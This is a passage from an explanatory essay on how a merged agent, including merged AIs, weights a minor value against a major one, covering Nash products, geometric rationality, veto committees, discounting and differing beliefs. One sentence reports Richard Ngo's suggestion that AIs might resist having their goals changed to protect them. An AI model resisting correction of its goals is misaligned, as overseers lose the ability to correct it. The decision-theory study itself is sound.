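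k(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where k is at least 0 and less than 1. With k = 0.5, giving the good to A scores 0.5, and tossing a coin scores 0.75. As k approaches 1, the function approaches the square of u₁ + u₂, which ranks options as a plain sum does.

A quadratic function doesn't guarantee the minor value a share, though. Suppose the agent maximizes 0.99u + 0.01v + kuv, where u and v are the expected fractions of the stock that go to a linear major value and a linear minor value. The last term favors sharing, but the minor value gets something only if k is above 0.98.

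A government that prefers coin tosses also seems unable to stop tossing. Once A has won, the government again faces a choice between giving A the good and tossing a coin, and the toss again looks better. Epstein and Segal answer that A and B no longer have equal claims, because B has already had a fair chance, and that a consistent government would take this into account. Harsanyi also objected that birth and upbringing already distribute advantages at random, and he saw no reason why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer. Epstein and Segal reply that their condition calls for a toss only when the options are equally good, which may no longer be true once birth and upbringing have distributed advantages.

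Merging parties can avoid the problem of repeated tosses, because an agent that cares only about the winner's goal has no reason to toss again. But the loser has a reason to back out, so the parties need a coin they both trust, and they should give up control of their assets before it lands.

### Dividing the property first

If the minor value starts with one unit and the major value with 99, each can keep what it has. Each value then has its own agent, which can satisfy all the axioms, and neither agent can take the other's property by reconsidering the division. A party that owns slightly more gets slightly more. A person who sets aside a fixed fraction of her income for charity has a similar arrangement.

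Giving the minor value a quarter of an uncertain stock was wasteful in the earlier example because that value had a concave curve. If both values are linear, the same split wastes nothing. If the stock is equally likely to be 100 or 400 units, the minor value gets 62.5 units on average and the major value gets 187.5. These add up to 250, the whole expected stock, so no other plan could be better for both.

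But keeping the property separate gives up the advantages of a merger. The parties must again bargain and enforce contracts, and each property right is only as secure as whatever protects it from the stronger party. A split also fails when a share is useless to the party that gets it. If Dai's AIs divide the universe in half, both get zero utility, and if they divide it 60–40, one of them gets zero.

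Cooperation may also produce a surplus that the parties must divide. John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. As *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains, on a completely flat frontier this means maximizing the surplus and splitting it equally. If a joint project turns holdings of 1 and 99 units into a total of 130, each party gains 15, and the minor one ends up with 16. An agent maximizing an equally weighted sum would also carry out the project, but would be indifferent to who received the extra 30 units.

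### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

Nash's product can have weights too. If each party would get nothing without a deal, the merged agent maximizes V^w · U^(1 − w). With two linear utilities, this divides the stock as a weighted sum of logarithms would, so the minor value's share equals its weight. Neither party can end up with nothing, because that would make the product zero. Raising the weight from 0.010 to 0.011 raises the share from 1 unit to 1.1.

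The parties need to agree on a zero point, which doesn't matter for a sum, but not on a scale, since multiplying V by 1,000 multiplies the product by the same factor for every division. Suppose the minor value would have 5 points even without any of the stock, and the parties don't subtract them, so its utility is x + 5. The agent then maximizes (x + 5)^0.01 · (100 − x)^0.99 and gives the minor value nothing.

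Armstrong objected that a product of utilities "makes no intrinsic sense at all", and that Nash's unweighted version ignores the parties' relative power. The parties can meet the second objection by setting the weights according to power. The first is harder to answer, because a merged agent that uses a product must violate one of Harsanyi's premises.

The premise it violates depends on what the agent multiplies. If it computes the product for each outcome and then takes the average, it satisfies independence but can override unanimous preferences. For example, with equal weights it would rather give each party 10 units and destroy the other 80 than toss a coin for all 100, because the toss leaves one party with nothing either way. Both parties would prefer the toss. If the agent instead multiplies the parties' expected utilities, it respects their unanimous preferences but violates independence.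 In Dai's example, if the successor is certain to achieve whichever goal it adopts, such an agent would pursue staples with a probability equal to the staple AI's weight.

An agent that multiplies expected utilities may also abandon its own plans. Epstein and Segal describe two people who must divide one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 points to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 points to a person, and two units are worth 3. To maximize the product of expected utilities, a planner should toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7 points. But if person 1 wins the health and the planner then recalculates the product, the original plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, while giving all the money to person 2 scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the planner gives person 2 the unit of money it had promised to person 1.

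Epstein and Segal prevent this by changing the formula after the toss to u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂. If the coin had landed the other way, person 2 would have had 12 and person 1 would have had 2. The original plan now scores 172 and the alternative 156, so the planner keeps its promise. But it has to remember an outcome that did not happen, which a planner that maximizes a weighted sum never has to do.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, accepts this consequence and rejects the independence axiom. He calls his approach geometric rationality, because it takes a geometric average of different parties' expected utilities, where Harsanyi's theorem requires an arithmetic one. *unpacking geometric rationality* (2025) reconstructs the idea from simpler pieces. In Garrabrant's main example, a married couple is deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers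 Boston more strongly. Bob also has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much better than either. The following utilities fit the story:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

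If California were not a possibility, they would choose Boston. When California has an 80 percent chance, they plan to move to Atlanta if that offer doesn't come, because Bob does well in the more likely case. This violates independence, which requires the choice between Atlanta and Boston to be the same whether or not California was possible.

A critic could try to exploit the couple by charging them a penny, after the offer fails to come, to switch from Atlanta to Boston, the city they would have chosen if California had never been possible. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay, because they are following the plan they chose when California was still possible. This makes the couple consistent, as long as Bob goes along with it. Bob would be much happier in Boston by then, so he is in the same position as the loser of a coin toss.

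A merger that multiplies the two values can therefore give the minor one a share equal to its weight, but only if the merged agent keeps to its original plan even when recalculating would favor a different one.

### Must a committee become a single agent?

If the minor value could veto any change, it would also keep its share. A committee whose members have vetoes has no single utility function, and John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members would do better by becoming one agent. Wentworth had earlier believed that such a committee was a stable alternative to a single utility maximizer, because nobody could exploit it.

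In one example, John and David share a pizza and receive a few random offers to exchange it for one with a different topping. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either topping. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. We can't treat these disagreements as ties. If mushroom tied with anchovy and anchovy tied with pepperoni, mushroom would have to tie with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

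They can do better by signing a contract before the offers arrive. With some probability John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and with some probability David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the two probabilities so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. This shifts some of the probability of mushroom to pepperoni. If 10 percentage points shift, each gains 0.1 points on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that committees will keep making such contracts until their preferences fit a single utility function.

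They mention several weaknesses in the argument. The members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they did think ahead when trading, the value of each pizza would depend on how much time was left. If the members expect different offers, they might not find probabilities that satisfy both. The argument also assumes that bargaining doesn't break down.

A committee with vetoes corresponds to a merged agent that has a set of utility functions instead of one, as in Danan and colleagues' version of Harsanyi's theorem. If the set contains both U and V, the agent counts a change as an improvement only if the change increases both. Suppose this committee divides 100 units between two members with linear values, and the minor member starts with one unit. Nothing is wasted, so no contract can make both members better off, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument gives the minor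 member no reason to give up its veto. If both could gain, the minor member should accept only a contract worth at least as much to it as the veto.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, suggested in *Coalitional agency* (2024) that AIs might resist having their many goals reduced to a single simple one, since most agents have reason to protect their existing goals. In 2025 he defended committees, starting from an example in which Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible. Their utilities are linear, so the frontier of possible divisions is flat. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or is indifferent between all divisions. If it is indifferent, it would take Bob's cake and give it to Alice for the slightest incentive. Tossing a coin would be fair, but the loser would have a strong incentive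 to back out.

Ngo also points out that Alice and Bob can lie about their utilities to get more weight. He therefore wants coalitions to use procedures that nobody can gain by manipulating. In the simplest, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece, so neither has to report a utility. For more complicated agents, he proposes internal prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans, and votes to settle values. He describes this work as vague and tentative, and concedes that such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own.

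Defenders of mergers respond to the problem of trust by arguing that once two AIs have jointly built and checked a successor, as Dai proposed, and given it their assets, neither can back out. Ngo answers that this works only if the AIs' code contains an explicit utility function. If the AIs are neural networks whose goals nobody can read, there is nothing to check or combine. He compares the situation to marriage, where few people would give their spouse complete control in exchange for a promise to take their interests into account.

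The two sides seem to disagree mainly on this point. If the parties can verify and bind their successor, they can draw lots once and then build an ordinary utility maximizer. If they can't, a minor value is safer with some power of its own, such as property, a veto or votes.

For votes, Ngo points to an existing proposal for random ballots, in which each voter's favorite option wins with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes. A value with 1 percent of the votes would have only a 1 percent chance of winning a given ballot. But if the coalition held a separate ballot for each of 10,000 equal parcels of land, that value would win about 100 of them on average.

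## Does it help if resources differ, or can serve both values at once?

A weighted sum of two linear utilities can divide parcels of land between the two values if the parcels differ. If the parcels are all alike, the sum gives every parcel to the major value, and the minor value gets land only through some other procedure, such as a separate ballot for each parcel.

### Several goods

Suppose a unit of good j is worth u_j points if it goes to the major value and v_j points if it goes to the minor one. With linear utilities, the agent can consider each good separately, because the worth of another hectare of forest doesn't depend on how much farmland anyone has. It gives good j to the minor value when w·v_j > (1 − w)·u_j, or

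v_j/u_j > (1 − w)/w.

With a weight of 0.01, the right-hand side is 99, so the minor value gets any good worth more than 99 times as many points to it as to the major value.

For example, suppose a merged agent has 1,000 hectares of land. Its major value is solar power, for which farmland is slightly better than scrub or forest. Its minor value is wildlife, most of which lives in a small ancient forest.

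| Land | Hectares | Major value, points per hectare | Minor value, points per hectare | Ratio | Weight above which the minor value gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 500 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Scrub | 495 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Ancient forest | 5 | 0.9 | 160 | 178 | 0.0056 |

With a weight of 0.01, the minor value gets only the forest. The forest is half a percent of the land, but it provides 80 percent of the points the minor value could get from all 1,000 hectares. The major value loses 4.5 points out of 1,000.

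This result also depends on how much the forest is worth to the major value. If the forest were worth 2 points per hectare for solar power, the ratio would fall to 80, and the minor value would lose all five hectares. The minor value would also have nothing if the forest burned down, since the agent wouldn't give it any scrub instead. A trader who owned 1 percent of each kind of land would be better protected. She could swap her farmland and scrub, worth about 10 points to the major value, for the rest of the forest, worth about 4.5. If the forest burned down before the swap, she would still own almost ten hectares.

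Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing*, prove that every efficient division among agents with linear utilities has a threshold of this kind for each pair of agents. Two agents can split a good only if the ratio of their values for it is exactly at the threshold or if it is worthless to both. In their example, Alice values a farm, a house and a car at 4, 2.5 and 1, while Bob values them at 1.25, 2 and 5. A merged agent that maximizes the weighted sum gives Alice nothing if her weight is below 0.24. She gets the farm above 0.24, the house as well above 0.44, and all three goods above 0.83. Both agents therefore receive something at any weight between 0.24 and 0.83, whereas with a single good they would both receive something only at one exact weight.

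The theorem also covers burdens, which the agent assigns to whichever value has the smaller weighted loss. This is bad for a minor value. Suppose the minor value has a weight of 0.01 and the major value 0.99, and a waste dump has to go on land belonging to one of them. Either value would lose 10 points by taking the dump. Putting it on the minor value's land lowers the weighted sum by 0.1, while putting it on the major value's land lowers the sum by 9.9. The minor value therefore gets every burden, except those that would hurt it more than 99 times as much as they would hurt the major value.

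How often would two values want different things? Forethought's essay on moral compromise lists four differences that could keep people trading even in a technologically mature society:

- **Natural resources:** some groups might want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space.
- **Location:** some might care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies.
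- **Time:** some might want resources soon, while others don't mind waiting.
- **Risk:** nobody may know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, and some groups might be more willing than others to bet on it.

Risk makes the goods depend on how the world turns out, but the other three differences fit the present model. Location could matter a great deal. Suppose the minor value depends only on our solar system, the major value depends equally on 100 billion star systems, and both utilities run from 0 to 1. Giving up one system lowers the major value's utility by one part in 100 billion, so a weight slightly above that is enough to secure our solar system for the minor value. A satiable value that needs one unit out of 100 billion faces the same condition. The minor value is linear, but only one unit of the good it depends on exists.

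### Dates as goods

A unit of resources this year and a unit in a hundred years are also different goods, and a patient value cares relatively more about the later one. Suppose R units arrive each year and nobody can store them. The minor value has a discount factor β, so that a point next year counts for β points now. The major value's discount factor is δ. If both utilities are logarithmic, the agent chooses x in year t to maximize

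w·β^t·ln x + (1 − w)·δ^t·ln(R − x).

This is the earlier problem of two logarithmic values, except that the weights are now w·β^t and (1 − w)·δ^t. The minor value's share of that year's resources is therefore

w·β^t / (w·β^t + (1 − w)·δ^t) = w / (w + (1 − w)·(δ/β)^t).

If the minor value has the higher discount factor, δ/β is less than 1, so (δ/β)^t shrinks toward zero over time. The minor value's share therefore approaches 1, however small its weight. The table uses discount factors of 0.99 for the minor value and 0.97 for the major one.

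| Year | Minor value's share, w = 0.01 | Minor value's share, w = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 7.2% | 0.0008% |
| 225 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| 677 | 99.99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Dividing a tiny weight by ten delays the year when the minor value's share reaches half by only about 113 years. If both values were linear, a minor value with a weight of 0.01 would get nothing through year 225 and everything from year 226 on, when (β/δ)^t first exceeds 99. Both results require the minor value to have the higher discount factor. If it had the lower one, its share in the logarithmic case would fall from 1 percent to 0.13 percent after a century and keep falling.

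The minor value gains less from getting nearly everything in later years if little is left by then. Suppose the agent starts with 1,000 units that it can store but not replenish. The minor value then receives an amount proportional to w·β^t in year t. Over all years, the minor and major values receive totals in the ratio w/(1 − β) to (1 − w)/(1 − δ). With a weight of 0.01, this ratio is 1 to 33, so the minor value gets about 29 of the 1,000 units. The two values still receive equal amounts around year 225, but they share only about 0.06 units that year, compared with 29 in the first.

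Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, analyze a more general version in which a group divides a new supply of resources at each moment. The group discounts the future at an average of its members' rates, in which members who tolerate larger swings in consumption count for more. For logarithmic utilities, this tolerance equals consumption, so the average shifts toward the patient members as their share grows. In our example with a yearly supply, the merged agent's discount rate falls from about 3 percent a year to about 1 percent. In another case, two members both need a minimum to survive and have linear utility above it. Both always get the minimum, and the whole surplus goes to the impatient one until a certain date and to the patient one afterward.

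Economists first found this result in theories of saving. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) traces it to Frank Ramsey's 1928 conjecture that the most patient people would eventually own all the capital in a society. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) confirmed it for the steady state of an economy in which households can save but can't borrow. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that, in continuous time, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. But *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin) finds that less patient households can also keep some capital if new people keep entering the economy with none.

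In Becker's model, impatient households lose their capital but still have their wages. A value inside a merged agent has no wages, so it is more like an impatient person in the economy with unlimited borrowing that Truman Bewley studied in 1982. Impatient people there borrow against their future income, and their consumption falls toward zero as they repay. It reaches zero in finite time if their first unit of consumption has finite marginal utility. According to Pakhnin, even a tiny difference in patience is enough for this.

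### Will the agent keep to its plan?

A patient minor value with a weight of 0.01 gets half of the yearly supply only after two centuries. In year 225, the agent might recalculate with its original weights, treating that year as year 0, and would then give the minor value 1 percent again.

Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) shows how such reversals arise. Constantine and Patience have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They share whatever they choose and maximize the sum of their utilities. If they can have 10 points each today or 15 each tomorrow, the sums are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. If they recalculate a day later, they will take the 10 instead. The version published in 2015 states that whenever members differ in patience, every efficient method of combining their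 preferences is time-inconsistent unless it follows just one member.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this theorem also assumes that the group judges the future in the same way at every date. Without that assumption, a group can be consistent if it updates each member's weight in proportion to that member's discount factor. In our notation, the minor value's weight in year t must be

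w·β^t / (w·β^t + (1 − w)·δ^t),

which is also its share of the yearly supply when both utilities are logarithmic. An agent that always counts from the date of the merger does this automatically.

In their example, twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who starts afresh with equal weights gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha. Millner and Heal think starting afresh more plausibly describes successive generations, since each generation decides for itself and earlier ones no longer have a say.

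*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the problem to artificial agents. Designers often give these agents a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Pitis proves that no reward of this kind can combine objectives with arbitrary discount factors while respecting Pareto indifference and keeping the agent consistent over time. In his example, an agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 points with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 points with a discount factor of 0.9.

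| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. If the agent forgets that it has already played, it makes the same choice every day and never works. This is the worst plan in the table, and the patient objective gets nothing. To avoid this, the agent has to remember something about its past.

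### One use that serves both values

So far each unit has served only one value. Forethought uses the term "hybrid good" for something that scores highly on several values. For example, if one group wants future beings to be as blissful as possible and another wants them to be wise, both groups might be happy with a society of blissful, wise beings. Tomasik suggests that some of his deep ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals that don't suffer when eaten, which would also suit the animal welfarists.

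Suppose a unit of resources brings one point to whichever value has it to itself. Put to a hybrid use, it brings h points to the major value and k points to the minor one. A weighted sum favors the hybrid over serving the major value alone when

w·k > (1 − w)·(1 − h).

If the minor value has weight w = 0.01 and gets k = 0.9 points from each unit put to hybrid use, the merged agent chooses the hybrid only when it lowers the major value's score by less than about 0.009 points per unit. If the hybrid lowers that score by 0.005 points per unit, the agent puts every unit to hybrid use, so with 100 units the minor value gets 90 points even though no resources are reserved for it. At 0.02 points per unit, the agent doesn't use the hybrid at all.

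Forethought doubts that two parties with linear values would gain much from hybrids. If each party had a galaxy and they found a use that satisfied both almost perfectly, each would only about double what it had. To gain a hundredfold, a party would need a hybrid that was close to ideal for about a hundred value systems. Such hybrids may be rare, because the best use of resources for a linear value is likely to be very specific. A design that produces the most bliss per unit of energy probably produces little wisdom. If the best hybrid is only 40 percent as good for each party as its own ideal use of the same resources, they do better to keep separate galaxies.

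The doubling applies to parties of equal size. A party that owns 1 unit out of 100 could gain almost a hundredfold from a perfect hybrid. But the other party could gain only 1 point, from 99 to 100, so it would refuse any hybrid that gave it less than 99 percent of the value per unit that it could otherwise get. Owning 1 percent of the resources therefore gives the small party about as much room for hybrids as a weight of 0.01 does in a merger.

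Similar values don't necessarily make hybrids easier to find. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but want people to worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both deities at once. Each would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than with the other, because her aims conflict less with theirs.

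### Many tiny weights on one good

A shared good can also be something that each party wants only slightly. Forethought considers a lone decision-maker with $100 trillion and utility √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g, where x is spending on his basic needs, y is spending on simulations of himself, and g is spending on a widely valued good. He spends nothing on g. Forethought then divides the money equally among ten billion people with the same utility function. Each person values spending on g no matter who pays for it, but cares only about their own basic needs and simulations.

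| Who decides | Basic needs | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the wealth | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When people decide separately, each has $10,000 and faces the same choice as the lone decision-maker. When they decide together, each person who gives up a dollar knows that everyone else is doing so too, so $10 billion goes to the shared good. That contribution is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 points to each person, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. Spending on basic needs falls from $400 to $100 per person, because the last dollar spent on them must now bring 0.05 points instead of 0.025. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

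We can describe the same result as a merger in which everyone has a weight of one in ten billion. A dollar of simulations adds to one person's term in the weighted sum, while a dollar of the shared good adds a little to all ten billion terms. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) proves a related result for groups whose members share what the group receives. In an efficient division, each good goes to a group with the largest sum of weighted utilities for it.

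The number of people matters because each person values simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good. With 4.9 billion people, the shared good would be worth a total of 0.0245 points per dollar and get no money. With 5.1 billion, it would be worth 0.0255 and get all the money not spent on basic needs.

For tiny weights to add up to a large purchase, they also have to be nearly equal. If one person's weight were 2.1 times the average, a dollar spent on his simulations would add slightly more to the sum than a dollar spent on the shared good. Because the utilities are linear, the merged agent would then spend about $99 trillion simulating him, and everyone else would get about $91 for basic needs.

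The calculation assumes that people have already agreed to decide together. If one person stayed out and kept her $10,000, she would have 260 points from private spending and 495 from the shared good the others paid for, compared with 505 if she joined. Everyone therefore has a reason to let the others pay. Forethought considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. In one example, 1,000 people each value the shared good 1 percent as much as their private good, and the contract requires 90 percent of them to pay a dollar. Each would gain about $8 on balance if the contract succeeded, but in the equilibrium Forethought calculates, it succeeds only about a third of the time. Forethought therefore prefers a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

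A lone decision-maker might also buy the shared good if he thinks his choice is evidence about what many similar agents elsewhere will choose. According to this idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, a dollar he spends on the shared good suggests that many others are spending a dollar on it too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this should influence him.

The effect of adding people depends on whether utilities are linear. If they are, only the strongest private claim competes with the shared good, and adding people doesn't strengthen that claim. With logarithmic utilities, every person's private claim gets a share. Suppose each person's utility is 0.99·ln x + 0.01·ln g, where x is the amount spent on that person's private good and g is the amount spent on the shared good. The merged agent then spends 1 percent of the total on the shared good whether there are ten people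 or ten billion, because the number of private claims grows as fast as the support for the shared good.

Spreading wealth can even reduce spending on the shared good. Forethought's earlier utility function is min(1, x) + k·g, where x is private spending and g is spending on the shared good. With this function, a lone decision-maker with 10,000 units spends 9,999 on the shared good. If 1,000 people share the same wealth, and their combined preference for the shared good is still too weak to outweigh anyone's private unit, they keep one unit each and spend 9,000 on the shared good.

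The most widely shared good won't always win, either. A billion nationalists who value their country's benefit 100 times as much as some universal good give the national good 100 billion units of support, while ten billion people who value the universal good give it only 10 billion.

### When one value's gain is the other's loss

Now suppose that the minor value wants exactly the opposite of what the major value wants, so that V = −U. The weighted sum becomes

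w·(−U) + (1 − w)·U = (1 − 2w)·U.

If the minor value's weight is below one half, the agent chooses what is best for the major value, which is the worst possible outcome for the minor one, so a weight of 0.49 is no better than a weight of zero. There is also no compromise, since any improvement for one value harms the other by the same amount.

Most conflicts between values are only partial. Tomasik imagines a robotics company whose training algorithm works extremely well but makes the robots suffer. The legislature allows the algorithm only where the company can show a clear need. A weighted sum produces a similar compromise. If the minor value has a weight of 0.01 and loses 50 points with each use of the algorithm, the agent uses it only for tasks where the major value gains more than 0.01 × 50/0.99, or about 0.51 points. The agent therefore avoids causing suffering only where an alternative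 is almost as good for the major value.

Opposed values also let the parties threaten each other. Forethought points out that if Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Bob may end up worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. Once they merge into a single agent, Alice and Bob can no longer threaten each other, but Alice could make her threat before the merger to get a larger weight.

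Conflict between other values can help a minor one. Toby Ord, whom Tomasik quotes, proposed in 2008 that charities for and against gun control cancel some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. In a weighted sum, opposed values cancel without any agreement. Suppose two exactly opposed values have weights of 0.495 each, and a third, unrelated value has a weight of 0.01. The first two terms add up to zero, so the merged agent maximizes the third value alone. If the opposed weights are 0.50 and 0.49 instead, the sum is 0.01·U + 0.01·V, where U is the opposed value with the larger weight and V is the third value, so U and V count equally.

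## What do uncertainty and differing beliefs do to a small weight?

Parties to a merger rarely know what their merged agent will have to divide, or how much each unit will be worth to them. If they agree about the probabilities, the mathematics hardly changes, because the agent can treat each possible situation as a separate good and use the same weights in all of them. In a situation with probability p, both values' terms in the weighted sum are multiplied by p, which cancels when the agent compares them.

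Suppose an agent divides 100 units of river water a year between irrigation, its major value with a weight of 0.99, and fish, its minor value with a weight of 0.01. In an ordinary year, irrigation gains 1 point per unit, and the fish gain 10 points from each of their first five units and nothing from further units. In a drought, which comes one year in fifty, irrigation gains 2 points per unit and the fish gain 400 from each of their first five. Moving a unit from irrigation to the fish in an ordinary year adds 0.1 to the weighted sum and subtracts 0.99, so the fish get nothing. In a drought, it adds 4 and subtracts 1.98, so they get five units.

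Someone who watched only ordinary years would miss the effect of the weight on fish. The fish get an average of a tenth of a unit a year, but that gives them about 45 percent of the points they could ever get from the river. The agent would do the same in a drought even if droughts came only once in a thousand years.

### Trading a small universe for a large one

In 2014, Dai described an extreme case of this pattern. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who wants her benefits soon. Both think it equally likely that the universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations in total or vastly more. Tom promises Eve his entire $1 million if the universe is small, and Eve promises him $100,000 if it is large. Tom is happy with these terms because his money would help to secure a good future, and a large universe has much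 more future to secure.

Dai's best guess was that the universe is small, so Tom would have to hand over what he had promised. Dai then applied the deal to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates who care about vast futures would have traded their votes in a small universe for votes in a large one, so if the universe is small, the other delegates now control the parliament.

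A weighted sum can produce the same result. Suppose the merged agent controls 100 units whatever the size of the universe. Its major value is linear, and each unit adds 1 point in a small universe and a million points in a large one. Its minor value needs five units in either case. The major value has a weight of 0.999 and the minor value 0.001, on a scale where each value's expected utility from all 100 units is 1.

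| What the parties know when they set the scale | What turns out to be true | Weighted gain per unit, major value | Weighted gain per unit, minor value | Who gets the five units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The universe is small | Small | 0.01 | 0.0002 | Major value |
| Either size is equally likely | Small | 0.00000002 | 0.0002 | Minor value |
| Either size is equally likely | Large | 0.02 | 0.0002 | Major value |

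Almost all of the linear value's expected utility comes from the large universe, so resources in the small one add very little to it. A weight of 0.001 is therefore enough to satisfy the bounded value in the small universe. If the bounded value could use all 100 units there, with utility rising steadily from 0 to 1, it would get all of them.

A linear minor value does best in the opposite case. Suppose the large universe has a 1 percent chance, and a linear value with a weight of 0.02 competes with a major value for which all 100 units count equally in either universe. The linear value gets nothing in the small universe and everything in the large one.

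It is less clear that a person should act on a trade she never made. Dai considered that his own parliament might not have existed when the size of the universe was in doubt, or that its delegates might not have been clever enough to make the deal. According to updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before it saw its evidence, which seems to require honoring the deal anyway. Dai found this counterintuitive and left the question open.

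One reply is that a person should honor only the deals her values would have made given the evidence she has now. This frees her from old mistakes about cosmology, but it also cancels every bet once the result is known, so her values lose whatever they expected to gain by betting. Another objection is that she might have been unable to keep her side of the bargain in a large universe. Years of extreme self-sacrifice could have made her less useful to the future.

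Hypothetical contracts may also be unnecessary. A philanthropist who discovers that the universe is large has reason to give more to long-term causes because her money does more good there. A merged agent with fixed weights and a fixed scale behaves the same way, so it carries out a trade like Tom and Eve's even if nobody agreed to one. It abandons the trade only if it resets the scale after learning the size of the universe.

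Dai returned to the trade in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) and accepted that a total utilitarian might reject it. He suggested that she could instead try to influence much richer universes, such as one whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Resources in our universe would then be useful to a linear value after all, which would leave less for a bounded one.

### A bet on the color of a cake

Tom and Eve agree about the probabilities and differ only in what they have at stake. Critch and Russell consider parties with different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

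The robot could always split the cake, which gives each of them 20, or it could give a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. Under the second policy, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects 27 by his. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the color.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the cake's color, the robot gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3. Breaking ties by color doesn't help, because at r = 1/3 the tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice never gets the whole cake. Under any fixed weight, at least one of them expects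 less than 27.

### How the weights must change

As before, fixed weights can pick out any efficient policy if the parties choose the whole policy at the start, except that each party's expected utility must now use that party's own beliefs. Critch and Russell work out how a robot following such a policy must behave after it has made some observations. At each step it has to multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to everything observed so far, taking the robot's own actions as given. For a minor value with starting weight w, the new weight is

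w·P_minor / (w·P_minor + (1 − w)·P_major),

where P_minor and P_major are those two probabilities. If the parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities are always equal, the weights never move, and Harsanyi's theorem applies as before.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule because an efficient policy for two parties is also an optimal policy for a robot that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In the proof, an imaginary coin toss at the start puts the robot either in Alice's world, where her beliefs are accurate and only her utility counts, or in Bob's. The probability of Alice's world is her initial weight. A red cake is evidence for Alice's world, so the robot gives her utility more weight after seeing one.

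With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9 and a green one lowers it to 0.1, enough to produce the bet. Suppose instead that Alice starts with a weight of only 0.1. If she and Bob had the same beliefs, she would get no cake, because her weight is below 1/3. With their actual beliefs, a red cake raises her weight to 0.5, and she gets half of it. She expects 0.9 × 20 = 18. Bob expects 29, only 1 less than if he owned the robot outright, because he doubts that the cake will be red. Alice gets something as long as her starting weight is above 1/19, or about 0.053.

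Repeated observations can make even much smaller weights matter. Suppose the minor value starts with a weight of 0.001, and one party assigns every observation twice the probability the other does.

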